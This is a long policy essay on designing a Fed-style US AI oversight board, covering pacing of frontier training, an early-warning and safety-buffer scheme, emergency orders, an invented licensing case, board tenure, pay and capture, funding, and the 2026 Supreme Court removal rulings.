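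In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Both sides can be right about the six weeks, because a company three months ahead of its rivals would give up half its lead, while the world would gain little if the rivals kept going. At the model's ratio, a year's delay at one company would gain only about three weeks, although the ratio may differ for longer delays.

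This is a good argument for a public body, which could bind every American developer at once, but a weaker one for controlling training runs in particular. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, developers could keep using existing models to research the next one during a ban on large training runs, then make up some of the lost time when it ended. An effective speed limit would have to cover computing for experiments and for AI agents that do research. The board would then have to ration the computing a laboratory uses every day, which would take far more inspection than counting training runs.

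The board would also have no authority in China. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. A domestic board with pacing powers could do much of what is needed on Amodei's view, but on Lifland's it would mainly serve to enforce a treaty within the United States, and it would have to be ready before the treaty was.

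### An early-warning system in two layers

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, presented in July 2026, sets out the fullest version of a central banker's approach. It covers models that companies use internally and has two layers with different functions.

Layer A makes sure somebody acts on a discovery. Suppose a company's testers, or outside researchers, find a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. They send a standard report to a government coordinator, who judges how serious it is and looks for similar reports from other companies. The coordinator passes it to the standing group of experts on the relevant threat, which could be cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group already has a written plan, which might start with disconnecting the model from the network and, in an extreme case, escalate to the National Security Council.

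The comparison across companies is the macroprudential part. If the same trick works on models at two companies within a few weeks, only the coordinator can see that the problem is general. Mehta would also track what the companies have in common, such as cloud providers, training data and testing tools, much as bank regulators track which banks have lent to one another. He concedes that regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could measure such links, and that equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist.

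Layer B gives each model a safety buffer, like the capital that banks must hold against risky assets. The buffer consists of testing, audits and restrictions, and it grows with the three scores Mehta proposes: computing weighted by autonomy and reach, hours of expert attack, and consistency of safe behaviour. In his example, a company uses an invented Model X as a research agent. The company has revealed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator scores it at the cautious end of the range. That doubles its first score, from 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵, and puts it in the strictest tier. This rule is attractive because a company that redacted its evidence would face tighter controls until it disclosed more.

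A model in the strictest tier needs at least 1,000 hours of expert attack, after discounts for testers who lack independence or full access. Model X falls short:

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
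| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

It also scores 0.62 for consistency, below the minimum of 0.75. The coordinator therefore limits its network access, bars its code from the company's products until an independent audit, forbids new users and tools, and orders more outside testing.

Even with the weights, the company could avoid letting outsiders in by having its own team work about 1,375 more hours to make up the missing 412. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work, which would help, but a fixed minimum of outside hours would be simpler.

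A deeper flaw in the comparison with bank capital is that a thousand hours of testing may make an accident less likely but provides no money to cover the damage if one happens. A bank that funds a tenth of its assets with its shareholders' money can lose a tenth of those assets before anyone else loses money. Compulsory insurance would be closer to capital, at least for harms small enough to insure. Mehta admits that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk and no lender of last resort, and that a critic could say his system imports "the appearance of rigour". He answers that the scores are first estimates, to be tested in exercises and corrected.

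Mehta also proposes a tool similar to an interest rate. Buffers across the industry would tighten when AI was advancing quickly and relax when it slowed, guided by a public index of how fast the most capable systems were growing. The coordinator could depart from the index but would have to explain why. The index would be based mainly on his first score, which does not capture a rise in autonomy across the whole industry, though Mehta supplements it with test results. Even so, companies would find it harder to lobby against a rule that tightened automatically in a surge than against a new decision each time.

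The whole system would start as a voluntary pilot in the Commerce Department, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation doing the technical work. The centre has no power to demand reports, and CNBC reported in July that its director had resigned after three months.

Stress tests could check whether the plans worked. Since the 2008 crisis, the Fed has used them to assess how large banks' capital would hold up in a severe recession. An AI board could simulate the theft of a model or a sudden failure of its safeguards, and time how long the company took to notice, tell others and shut off access. Mehta proposes exercises of this kind. But companies could rehearse for the tests. In late 2024, after pressure from large banks, the Fed said it would publish its scenarios for comment beforehand, which, as Tarullo observes, gives the banks an early look. AI companies would ask for the same,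 and they would have a fair point about predictability, but the board would learn little about a company's defences from a drill it had announced in advance.

Central banks already run exercises about AI, but these cover the financial system rather than AI developers. Pringle's *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (2026) reports that Fed staff are preparing plans for outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure. Arab News' *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk* describes Bank of England simulations in which AI agents all sell at once in a falling market. An AI board could use the results to see which model failures would do the most damage outside the AI industry.

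### Emergency orders

The US government had no emergency power designed for AI in June 2026, so it used export controls as a makeshift one, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then let the company restore Mythos to a group of "trusted partners", as Albergotti and Smith reported on 26 June in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls entirely by the end of the month.

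Export controls were usefully fast but a poor fit, since they depend on who is foreign rather than on what a model can do. A purpose-made power could be narrower, letting the board order a developer to switch off one ability, block one group of users or suspend the model. The order could take effect within hours and would lapse after a few days unless the full board confirmed it. Trusted users such as hospitals would need a way to keep working, or the board would hesitate to use the power.

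### Eight meetings a year

The FOMC's eight scheduled meetings a year are about six and a half weeks apart. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, models would improve as much between two meetings as they used to in about twelve weeks. With all developers in the data, METR's estimate was 1.4 times, which is equivalent to about nine weeks at the old pace. The government imposed, loosened and lifted its controls on Mythos 5 in less time than the gap between two meetings.

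The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. If that proved right, a board that followed the Fed's calendar would have at most eight scheduled meetings before then.

Meeting every week would not solve this, because good tests take time and members who voted weekly would mostly be approving what their staff proposed. It would be better to use different procedures for different decisions. The full board could revise thresholds and standards on a fixed calendar so that companies can plan. Staff could handle routine approvals under those standards, and one member could always be on call for emergencies. The board would then depend heavily on how well it wrote its instructions to staff, which is where Tarullo thinks bank supervision goes wrong.

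### An invented case

Suppose the board has the powers and mandate sketched so far, and on 1 March a developer tells it that a new model is finished. In the developer's own tests, the model broke into seven of ten mock corporate networks, while its predecessor broke into two. All the figures in this example are made up.

The board deals with the risk of theft before it decides on release, because someone could steal the model before the vote. Its resident examiners find that 300 employees can copy the model, and the board orders the company to reduce that number to 20. The examiners also find that the developer left a test out of its application. In that test, several copies of the model worked together and got in faster.

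A separate testing body runs its own trials for three weeks. With better tools and more computing, the model breaks into nine networks. The best downloadable model breaks into three, so this one would give attackers much that they don't already have. With the model's safeguards on, a team of experts needs 40 hours to extract help with an attack, short of the 100 hours the President has set as the level of protection. The model has also found 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers can fix about 60 a day.

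On 25 March the board's seven members vote. General release would break the President's standard and give attackers 50 days in which some of those flaws were still open. Refusal would leave the flaws for whoever builds the next such model. Five members vote for a limited release, and two vote to refuse because they doubt that the company can keep the model from being stolen. The tests cannot settle that disagreement. The majority attaches these conditions:

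- For 60 days, only approved defenders may use the model. Public bodies such as the Fed get access by right.
- General release must wait until the safeguards withstand 100 hours of attack.
- The company may not publish the model weights, and must report any serious misuse within 24 hours.
- The board will review the conditions early if a comparable model appears elsewhere.

The 60 days allow 50 days for repairs and ten for installing them. Ten days is optimistic, because many organisations take months to install an update. The company could challenge the conditions in court, but it prefers a limited release in March to a lawsuit.

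On 24 May the testers try again and need 130 hours, so the board allows general release. Five weeks later the testers find a new method that takes 15 hours. The member on call orders the company to switch off the model's hacking abilities within a day, and the full board confirms the order that week. The company needs nine days to fix the problem. Meanwhile, firms that used the model to guard their networks lose that protection. If the board had let the company publish the weights in May, attackers would have kept the hacking abilities despite the order.

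If a foreign company had released an equally capable model on 20 April, the early-review condition would have applied. By then, withholding the American model from the public would have protected few people, and defenders would have needed it more. The board could have widened access within days, but the members who had voted to refuse might well have seen the foreign release as a reason to tighten security first.

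When the board made its decision in March, it also published a forecast that the safeguards would hold for a year once they met the standard, but they held for five weeks. The board now has reason to demand a wider margin from the next applicant, though its next forecast also deserves less trust.

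## Who would sit on it, and who would pay for it?

In the invented case, five members voted for a limited release and two voted to refuse. If a president had replaced two of the five with more cautious people, the board would have refused. A president can count on filling that many seats in four years on a board built like the Fed's, with seven members and staggered fourteen-year terms.

On a five-seat board with five-year terms, one seat opens every year, so a president fills four of the five seats in four years. If seats open at even intervals, that share is four divided by the length of a term in years, whatever the size of the board.

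| Design | Seats opening in four years | Seats opening in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Nine seats, nine-year terms | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Seven seats, seven-year terms | 4 of 7 | All 7 |
| Five seats, five-year terms | 4 of 5 | All 5 |

These figures assume that everyone serves a full term, which Fed governors rarely do. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* puts their median tenure at a little over five years. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* add up to 102 appointments and reappointments between 1936 and May 2026, or about four and a half every four years, more than twice what the design implies. Jimmy Carter appointed six governors in a single term. Members of an AI board might leave even sooner, because companies would offer them much more money.

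*Making the Federal Reserve Fully Public* (Haedtler, Levin and Wilson, 2016) proposes giving every Fed policymaker a single seven-year term and appointing only people who intend to finish it. The heads of the European Central Bank and the Bank of England each serve one eight-year term. A member who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the president. But seven-year terms would let a president fill a majority of the seats in four years, and fourteen-year terms are long for AI, since someone who began one in January 2012 would have served more than ten years before ChatGPT existed. Nine seats with nine-year terms look like a better compromise.

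Empty seats can also change who holds power. Haedtler and his co-authors found that the governors had a majority of the votes at only half of the FOMC's meetings from 2001 to 2008, and at fewer than a third from then until 2016, because the Senate was slow to confirm new ones. As a partial remedy, a Fed governor may stay on after a term expires until a successor arrives, and the president may not appoint acting governors. An AI board would need both rules, and a quorum low enough for it to issue an emergency order with three seats empty.

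The first appointments would matter most. Someone has to fill all nine seats at once, with first terms of one to nine years so that later openings are spread out. A president who filled the board on taking office would then fill four more seats as the shortest terms ended. The next president would also fill four, so the first president's appointees would still hold five of the nine seats after eight years. A limit on members from one party would be most useful for the first appointments. The Fed has no such limit, and a president could get around one by choosing a member of the other party who agreed with them, but a limit would at least make it harder to appoint a like-minded first board.

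### Who knows enough?

The law on Fed governors gives little guidance on expertise. It calls for fair representation of financial, agricultural, industrial and commercial interests, allows no more than one governor from each Federal Reserve district, and requires one with experience of working in or supervising small banks. Haedtler and his co-authors say that presidents have mostly ignored the regional rule. A list of interests to represent would suit an AI board even less, because its members would have to judge evidence.

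The invented case called for several kinds of evidence. AI researchers and security specialists could judge whether the tests of the model's hacking ability were any good. An economist could estimate what a 60-day delay would cost, and a lawyer could say whether the conditions would survive a challenge. If the model had helped with pathogens, the board would have needed a public health expert who knew how quickly hospitals could respond. For the worst dangers, the board would need more than one expert in each field. A lone biologist would in effect decide every vote on biological weapons, because no colleague could check the argument.

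People outside the companies may not be able to judge frontier models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that expertise in testing has increasingly moved into the private sector and that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, so they know how little of this expertise the government has. But METR's small team formed its own view of Anthropic's research in eleven weeks once it had access. Outsiders can apparently do this work if they are good enough and the company has to give them access. The body's members would not need to be able to run the tests themselves, provided they could tell when their staff had run them badly.

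### The pay gap

The chair of the Fed earns $203,500 a year and the other governors $183,100, according to the Federal Reserve. The top two rates on the Office of Personnel Management's pay scale for senior officials, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), are higher, at $253,100 and $228,000. The difference probably comes from a pay freeze that Congress has kept extending for certain political appointees.

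Pay for the technical staff would matter more. The OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists salaries of $151,661 to $228,000 for senior scientists and other senior professionals in government. An agency can also hire outside experts by the day. NIST, the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre, lists a maximum of about $630 a day in its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026).

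Anthropic's visa filings show two technical employees with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026). The higher salary is six times the government's maximum for a senior scientist. The job title is too vague to show whether the two are researchers or executives. The filings cover only some of the staff and omit shares, which can be worth far more than salary. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI's stock-based pay had risen more than fivefold in a year.

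Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was aiming for a $2 trillion valuation in its initial public offering. Even at $1.75 trillion, an employee with 0.001% of the company would hold shares worth $17.5 million. A government scientist paid $228,000 a year would need almost 77 years to earn that much.

Congress could exempt the board from the ordinary pay scales. Paying 200 testers $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year, which is little for a programme meant to prevent catastrophes. But the salaries would be politically awkward because the president earns $400,000, and they still would not match the shares that AI companies offer. Nguyen and her colleagues prefer to build a profession, with stable careers and scholarships that graduates repay through public service, as the intelligence agencies do. That could work well over ten years but would do little for a board that opened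 next year. In the meantime, the board might recruit people who had already made their money at an AI company. They could afford the pay cut and would know where to look for problems. But they would also have friends in the industry, and they would own a lot of its stock unless the law made them sell it.

### How capture would happen

Regulatory capture often keeps newcomers out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years of regulating American airlines never approved a new major ("trunk") carrier. A board that licensed frontier models could similarly protect today's leading developers, even if its members sincerely believed they were protecting the public. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also warns against AI rules that lock in a few incumbents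 and their investors.

This can happen without bribery. Examiners may have studied under the same professors and worked at the same laboratories as the engineers they examine, so the engineers' assumptions feel natural to them. Examiners also rely on the company to explain its systems. Even a company that must hand over its records can choose which engineer to send to a meeting and how much help to offer, and it may offer more to examiners known to be friendly.

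The hope of a later job is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an examiner earns $200,000 and has a 20 percent chance of moving to a company that pays $1.2 million. If one harsh report would cut that chance to 10 percent, writing it would cost the examiner an expected $100,000 for each year they could have held the new job, or half their public salary. A harsh report could also improve the examiner's chances, since a company may want to hire whoever found a flaw that its own staff missed. That is more likely when the flaw is technical and indisputable than when the examiner has merely argued for caution.

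AI companies seem to recognise how strongly money can influence people. Fortune, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. An examiner who hopes to join the company has a similar conflict of interest, even without owning shares.

### Do the usual remedies work?

A ban on holding shares is the simplest remedy, but a regulator may start supervising a company whose shares its members already own. The New York Fed's chairman in 2008 was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs, which the Fed did not supervise when he took the post that January. In September, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which put it under the Fed's supervision and made him ineligible. The GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011) recounts that the New York Fed asked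 for a waiver, and that while the request was pending he acquired more Goldman stock through an automatic purchase plan that the Fed did not know about. The Board of Governors granted the waiver in January 2009, and he resigned in May.

An AI board could easily run into the same problem. A member might own stock in a retailer or a chip designer that then trained a frontier model. The ban should therefore cover every company the board could plausibly come to oversee, and let members hold only broad funds. It should also cover options and promises of future shares, which former employees often keep.

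Cooling-off periods, which bar officials from joining a regulated company for some time after they leave, only reduce the value of a later job. A job paying $1.2 million would still be worth having if the examiner in the example had to wait two years for it. The wait would hurt more in AI than in banking, because AI skills go out of date quickly. That makes the rule a stronger deterrent, but it also makes good people less willing to take the public job. The board could pay former staff their old salary during the wait, and apply the longest bans to members and senior examiners.

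Another remedy is to give people from outside the industry most of the seats. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. Nguyen and her colleagues report continuing worries about "composition drift", in which the public governors' own interests shift until they are a public majority in name only. A consultant with one AI company as a client may count as a member of the public when appointed and have three such clients a few years later. Annual disclosure of clients and income would address this if members who no longer qualified as outsiders lost their seats.

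None of these rules addresses the board's reliance on companies for information. Having its own technical staff would help, because testers who can run a model themselves do not have to accept the developer's account of it. But these testers are also the people the companies would most like to hire, so the board would do well to send different examiners to a company every couple of years and have a second team repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's results.

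### The bankers on the Reserve Banks' boards

AI companies might ask for seats, arguing that they understand the technology best. The Reserve Banks are a useful precedent, since commercial banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors.

During the 2008 crisis this arrangement looked terrible. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that at least 18 current and former directors from nine of the twelve Reserve Banks had ties to institutions that had used the Fed's emergency lending programmes. The chief executive of JPMorgan Chase sat on the New York Fed's board while his bank took part in several of them. The head of Lehman Brothers also sat on that board and resigned shortly before his firm went bankrupt.

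The auditors found no evidence that the Reserve Banks' boards had decided who could borrow or on what terms, or that the Fed had favoured the directors' firms. Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, emphasised this in a letter quoted in American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*, and said that safeguards were already in place. But New York Fed staff did consult some of the directors, as company executives, while designing the programmes. General Electric's chief executive was a director, and the company was one of the largest issuers of commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt. The New York Fed asked the company for advice on a programme to support that market. The Fed said it would have asked General Electric anyway, which is believable, but the public had no way to tell whether the Fed was getting good advice or doing the company a favour.

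Congress and the Fed then narrowed the bankers' role. Since 2010, the three directors who represent the banks have had no vote on their Reserve Bank's president. According to the New York Fed's *Board of Directors*, the bank's bylaws also exclude them from decisions on its supervision group's budget and staff. The New York Fed now also records certain contacts with directors.

Haedtler and his co-authors thought this did not go far enough, and would bar anyone affiliated with a supervised institution from serving as a director. When three Reserve Bank presidencies came open after 2014, all three went to people with past ties to the same large bank. Two of them had taken part in the search that selected them. The Manhattan Institute's *Moving Left* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that newer directors are less likely to have the banking experience that some of their oversight duties require.

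Giving industry seats on the board would be worse for AI than for banking. The United States has thousands of banks, so a director from one usually has little to gain from a decision about another. But it has only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a company with a seat could read its closest rival's confidential test results and then vote to delay that rival's model. The companies could share their knowledge just as well through an advisory council that had no votes, had no access to confidential information, and published its advice.

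### A private attempt at independence

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Bernanke had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group meant to hold the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and take none of its profits, and the company pays them only for their time. They advise its leaders on the risks of AI and can appoint members of its board.

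These financial rules are about as strict as anyone could ask of a public regulator, and the power to appoint directors gives the trustees more than moral influence. The trust is weaker as an outside check. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which prevents a president or senator from packing the trust but also leaves voters without a say in it. Stockholders also elect some of the directors. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports sceptics' view that a trust which names only some of the directors has real but limited power. Supporters reply that ignoring somebody like Bernanke would damage the company's reputation.

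Both could be right, but the trust's job differs from that of an AI board. Trustees may persuade Anthropic to hold back a model, but they have no authority over a rival that releases a similar one. The appointment also shows how small the pool of candidates is. Bernanke, a former Fed chairman who has studied financial panics, would be an obvious choice for an AI board, but his place on the trust might now disqualify him under a strict conflict-of-interest rule.

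### Three ways to pay for it

Congress funds most agencies through annual appropriations, which give elected politicians regular control over spending but also let them punish an agency without changing its powers. A committee that disliked one of the AI board's decisions could cut its testing budget, leaving the board legally required to examine models it could not afford to test. The freeze on senior officials' pay, which Congress extended in a stopgap spending law, shows how easily a budget dispute can also affect recruitment.

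The Fed avoids this because it buys bonds with money it creates. If a billion dollars of bonds pay 4 percent and the Fed pays banks 3 percent on the reserves it created to buy them, it earns $10 million a year. It covers its expenses from such income and normally sends the rest to the Treasury. It can lose money when it has to pay banks more than its bonds earn. An AI board could not create money, so it would first have to get the billion dollars from someone else.

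Congress could give the board an endowment. The board would need $12.5 billion, invested at 4 percent, to spend $500 million a year. That would be a large sum to set aside for one agency, and a later Congress could take it back. The board could also sell testing services, which would bring in money sooner but give it a reason to please its customers.

A more practical model is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lending to households. Sidley's *US Supreme Court Rejects Existential Threat to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024) explains that in 2010 Congress let the bureau draw its budget from the Fed, up to 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses. Trade associations representing payday lenders sued. They argued that an open-ended right to draw whatever amount the bureau chose was not an appropriation made by law, which the Constitution requires before money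 may leave the Treasury.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding by seven votes to two. The majority held that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The bureau's statute specified both the source and the purpose, and it set a cap. The majority rejected the argument that Congress must renew an agency's funding regularly, because the Constitution sets a time limit only on money for armies. It also noted that the first Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves from the fees and commissions they collected.

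The ruling suggests that an AI board could lawfully have a standing source of income, whether from the Fed or from a levy on developers. Drawing on the Fed would be odd for an agency that had nothing to do with banking. Lumiere and Poulos both prefer to charge the industry, which at least makes the companies that create the risk pay for its oversight.

Nguyen and her colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit rating agencies are paid. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to judge how safe they are, and if the agency is too strict, the company can hire another one. Before the 2008 crisis, agencies paid this way gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI company that hires its own evaluator can also switch to a less strict one, and it can refuse to let an evaluator see its next model.

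The comparison is weaker for a compulsory levy, because a developer could not take its money to a more lenient regulator. The levy's design would still matter, because a fee for each approved model would reward the board for approving models. A flat annual fee of $10 million would take 0.02 percent of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion and 10 percent from one earning $100 million, which would protect incumbents from smaller competitors. A levy of 1 percent on AI revenue above some minimum would avoid both problems and raise $500 million from $50 billion of revenue above that minimum.

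Nguyen and her colleagues would go further, using only money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. Companies would also have to commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. For a public board, Congress could get much the same effect by sending the levy to the Treasury and giving the board a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, regardless of how much the levy raised. Blocking a model would then not reduce the board's budget.

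Companies that resented the board could still ask Congress to cut its funding. In 2025, the year after the consumer bureau won in court, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 percent.

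## Can Congress still make an agency independent of the president?

Congress can still give a regulator long terms and its own income, but in almost every case it can no longer stop the president from firing the regulator's leaders without cause. The Supreme Court decided this on 29 June 2026 in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The same day, it let the Fed keep its for-cause protection. Unless an AI board qualified for the Fed's exception, the president could fire its members at will.

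### How the rule changed

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must see that the laws are carried out. It sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but not whether they may fire them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that they may. Woodrow Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Court reasoned that no president can execute the laws alone, so presidents must be free to remove the people who do it for them.

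Nine years later the Court allowed an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It described the FTC as acting partly like a court and partly like a legislature, with "no part of the executive power". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied this ruling broadly to boards with several members.

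In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Court refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bamzai and Nielson note in *Article II and the Federal Reserve* (2025) that these cases still allowed the exception for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. Someone designing an AI commission in 2021 could reasonably have hoped that courts would uphold its independence if it had five members.

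Hope that Congress could still make an agency independent faded in May 2025. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, a short order, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two officials he had fired from labour boards out of office while they sued. The majority did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, but it said the Fed was different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

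### The two rulings of June 2026

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to dismiss her, and it overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion relied on three of the FTC's powers: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing them in federal court. Roberts concluded that all three are executive powers, so the president must control the people who use them. Each of the four American designs for an AI board includes powers of this kind. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026),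 the ruling exposes the heads of most independent agencies to dismissal at will.

If Congress ignored the ruling and gave an AI board sweeping powers because it expected the members to be independent, a court could hand those powers to the president. The majority noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck out the unlawful protection against removal and left the rest of the agency standing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, worried that the president had just gained such powers across the government. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, he wrote, but perhaps not a new rule from another agency and a prosecution from a third. Congress would struggle to take the powers back, because a president could veto the attempt.

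Congress could write the law so that the board's licensing power lapses if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. That would keep the power out of the president's hands, but it could also leave frontier models without a regulator, with the timing set by the court.

The Fed's case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038. He cited allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*.

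The majority ruled for Cook only on procedural grounds, finding that the law entitled her to a statement of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that a social media post demanding her resignation provided neither. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows a proper procedure. But the majority also held that courts may review a president's reasons for a removal, that "cause" requires something substantial, and that the Fed's protection is constitutional.

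### Could an AI board share the Fed's exception?

The majority in *Cook* relied partly on the Fed's structure, in which commercial banks own the Reserve Banks and Congress does not control the budget. Congress could imitate this by having AI companies own regional testing centres, but that would give them a share in their own regulator to support a legal argument that might fail anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent that the Board of Governors, where Cook sits, is a federal agency, no matter how private the Reserve Banks are.

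The majority put more weight on the Federal Reserve's historical predecessors. The first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and left its management to directors who answered to private stockholders. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts took this as evidence that the founding generation thought central banking could be outside the president's control.

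An AI board has no such predecessors. Slaughter's side offered three early commissions, which dealt with war debts, the national debt and the mint, as precedents for the FTC. The majority in *Slaughter* answered that the president could remove the members of all three. Advocates of an AI board are even less likely to find an eighteenth-century precedent for supervising a dangerous technology.

Thomas thought even the Fed's claimed descent from the two early banks was mostly invented. Those banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a panic. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas called the architect of the Federal Reserve Act, took the German Reichsbank as his model and complained in 1907 that American banking was about where Europe's had been under the Medicis. The Fed's Board can also fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, which neither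 early bank could do. The majority replied that the tradition may develop along with the economy, provided that monetary policy stays free of politics.

The best argument for an AI board's independence is that it would serve a similar purpose to the Fed's. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, wanted private directors because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". This resembles the worry about time inconsistency, and a government could face a similar temptation to release an unsafe model. But if such temptation were enough to qualify for the exception, the environmental and workplace safety agencies could claim it too, and *Slaughter* would mean very little. The majority in *Cook* avoided this by limiting its principle to monetary policy.

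Bamzai and Nielson, who wrote before the June rulings, had a better explanation of why monetary policy might be special. Congress can influence the money supply through ordinary banking, as it did with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which did not need a president's supervision because they exercised no executive power. Fines, enforcement actions and consumer protection rules are different because they bind people who never agreed to deal with the bank. Bamzai and Nielson concluded that Congress could insulate the Fed's monetary policy from the president but should move its inherently executive regulatory work elsewhere.

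This reasoning counts against an independent AI board, because its work would resemble bank supervision, the part of the Fed's work that Bamzai and Nielson thought Congress could not protect from presidential control. A public corporation that rented out its own AI chips would be closer to their model, but developers with their own chips could ignore it.

Kavanaugh added a practical reason in a separate opinion, writing that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That reason does not apply to an AI board that does not exist yet, because nobody depends on it. The government had also conceded that the Fed's protection was lawful, and a president has little reason to make the same concession for a new agency with power over the country's most valuable companies.

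### Is there a principle behind it?

Several justices doubt that there is a principled reason to treat the Fed differently from other agencies. Justice Clarence Thomas accused the majority in *Cook* of contradicting itself by holding that the president has all the executive power and also that the Fed's Board may use some of it independently. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, but in *Cook* she asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" She also wondered whether all the Fed's regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy, and whether history might justify other exceptions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, disagreed with Thomas about the Bank of the United States, which she thought showed that Congress may shield agencies in general from presidential control.

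The critics' reasoning is stronger. If the FTC is executive because it writes binding rules and issues fines, then so is the Fed's Board. Bamzai and Nielson's argument could justify an exception for interest rates alone, but the Court protected the governors in everything they currently do.

This principle is weak, but it can still be secure law because five justices support it. Three of them would probably protect an AI board too, because they would protect agencies like the FTC. The other two, Roberts and Kavanaugh, would not, based on their reasoning in *Slaughter*. An AI board would therefore need two more votes, and nothing in either ruling suggests which justices would provide them.

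### What Congress can still protect

Roberts wrote for the majority in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work. This basis for independence suits AI better than the Fed's exception does. He repeated a distinction from a 1976 case between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate.

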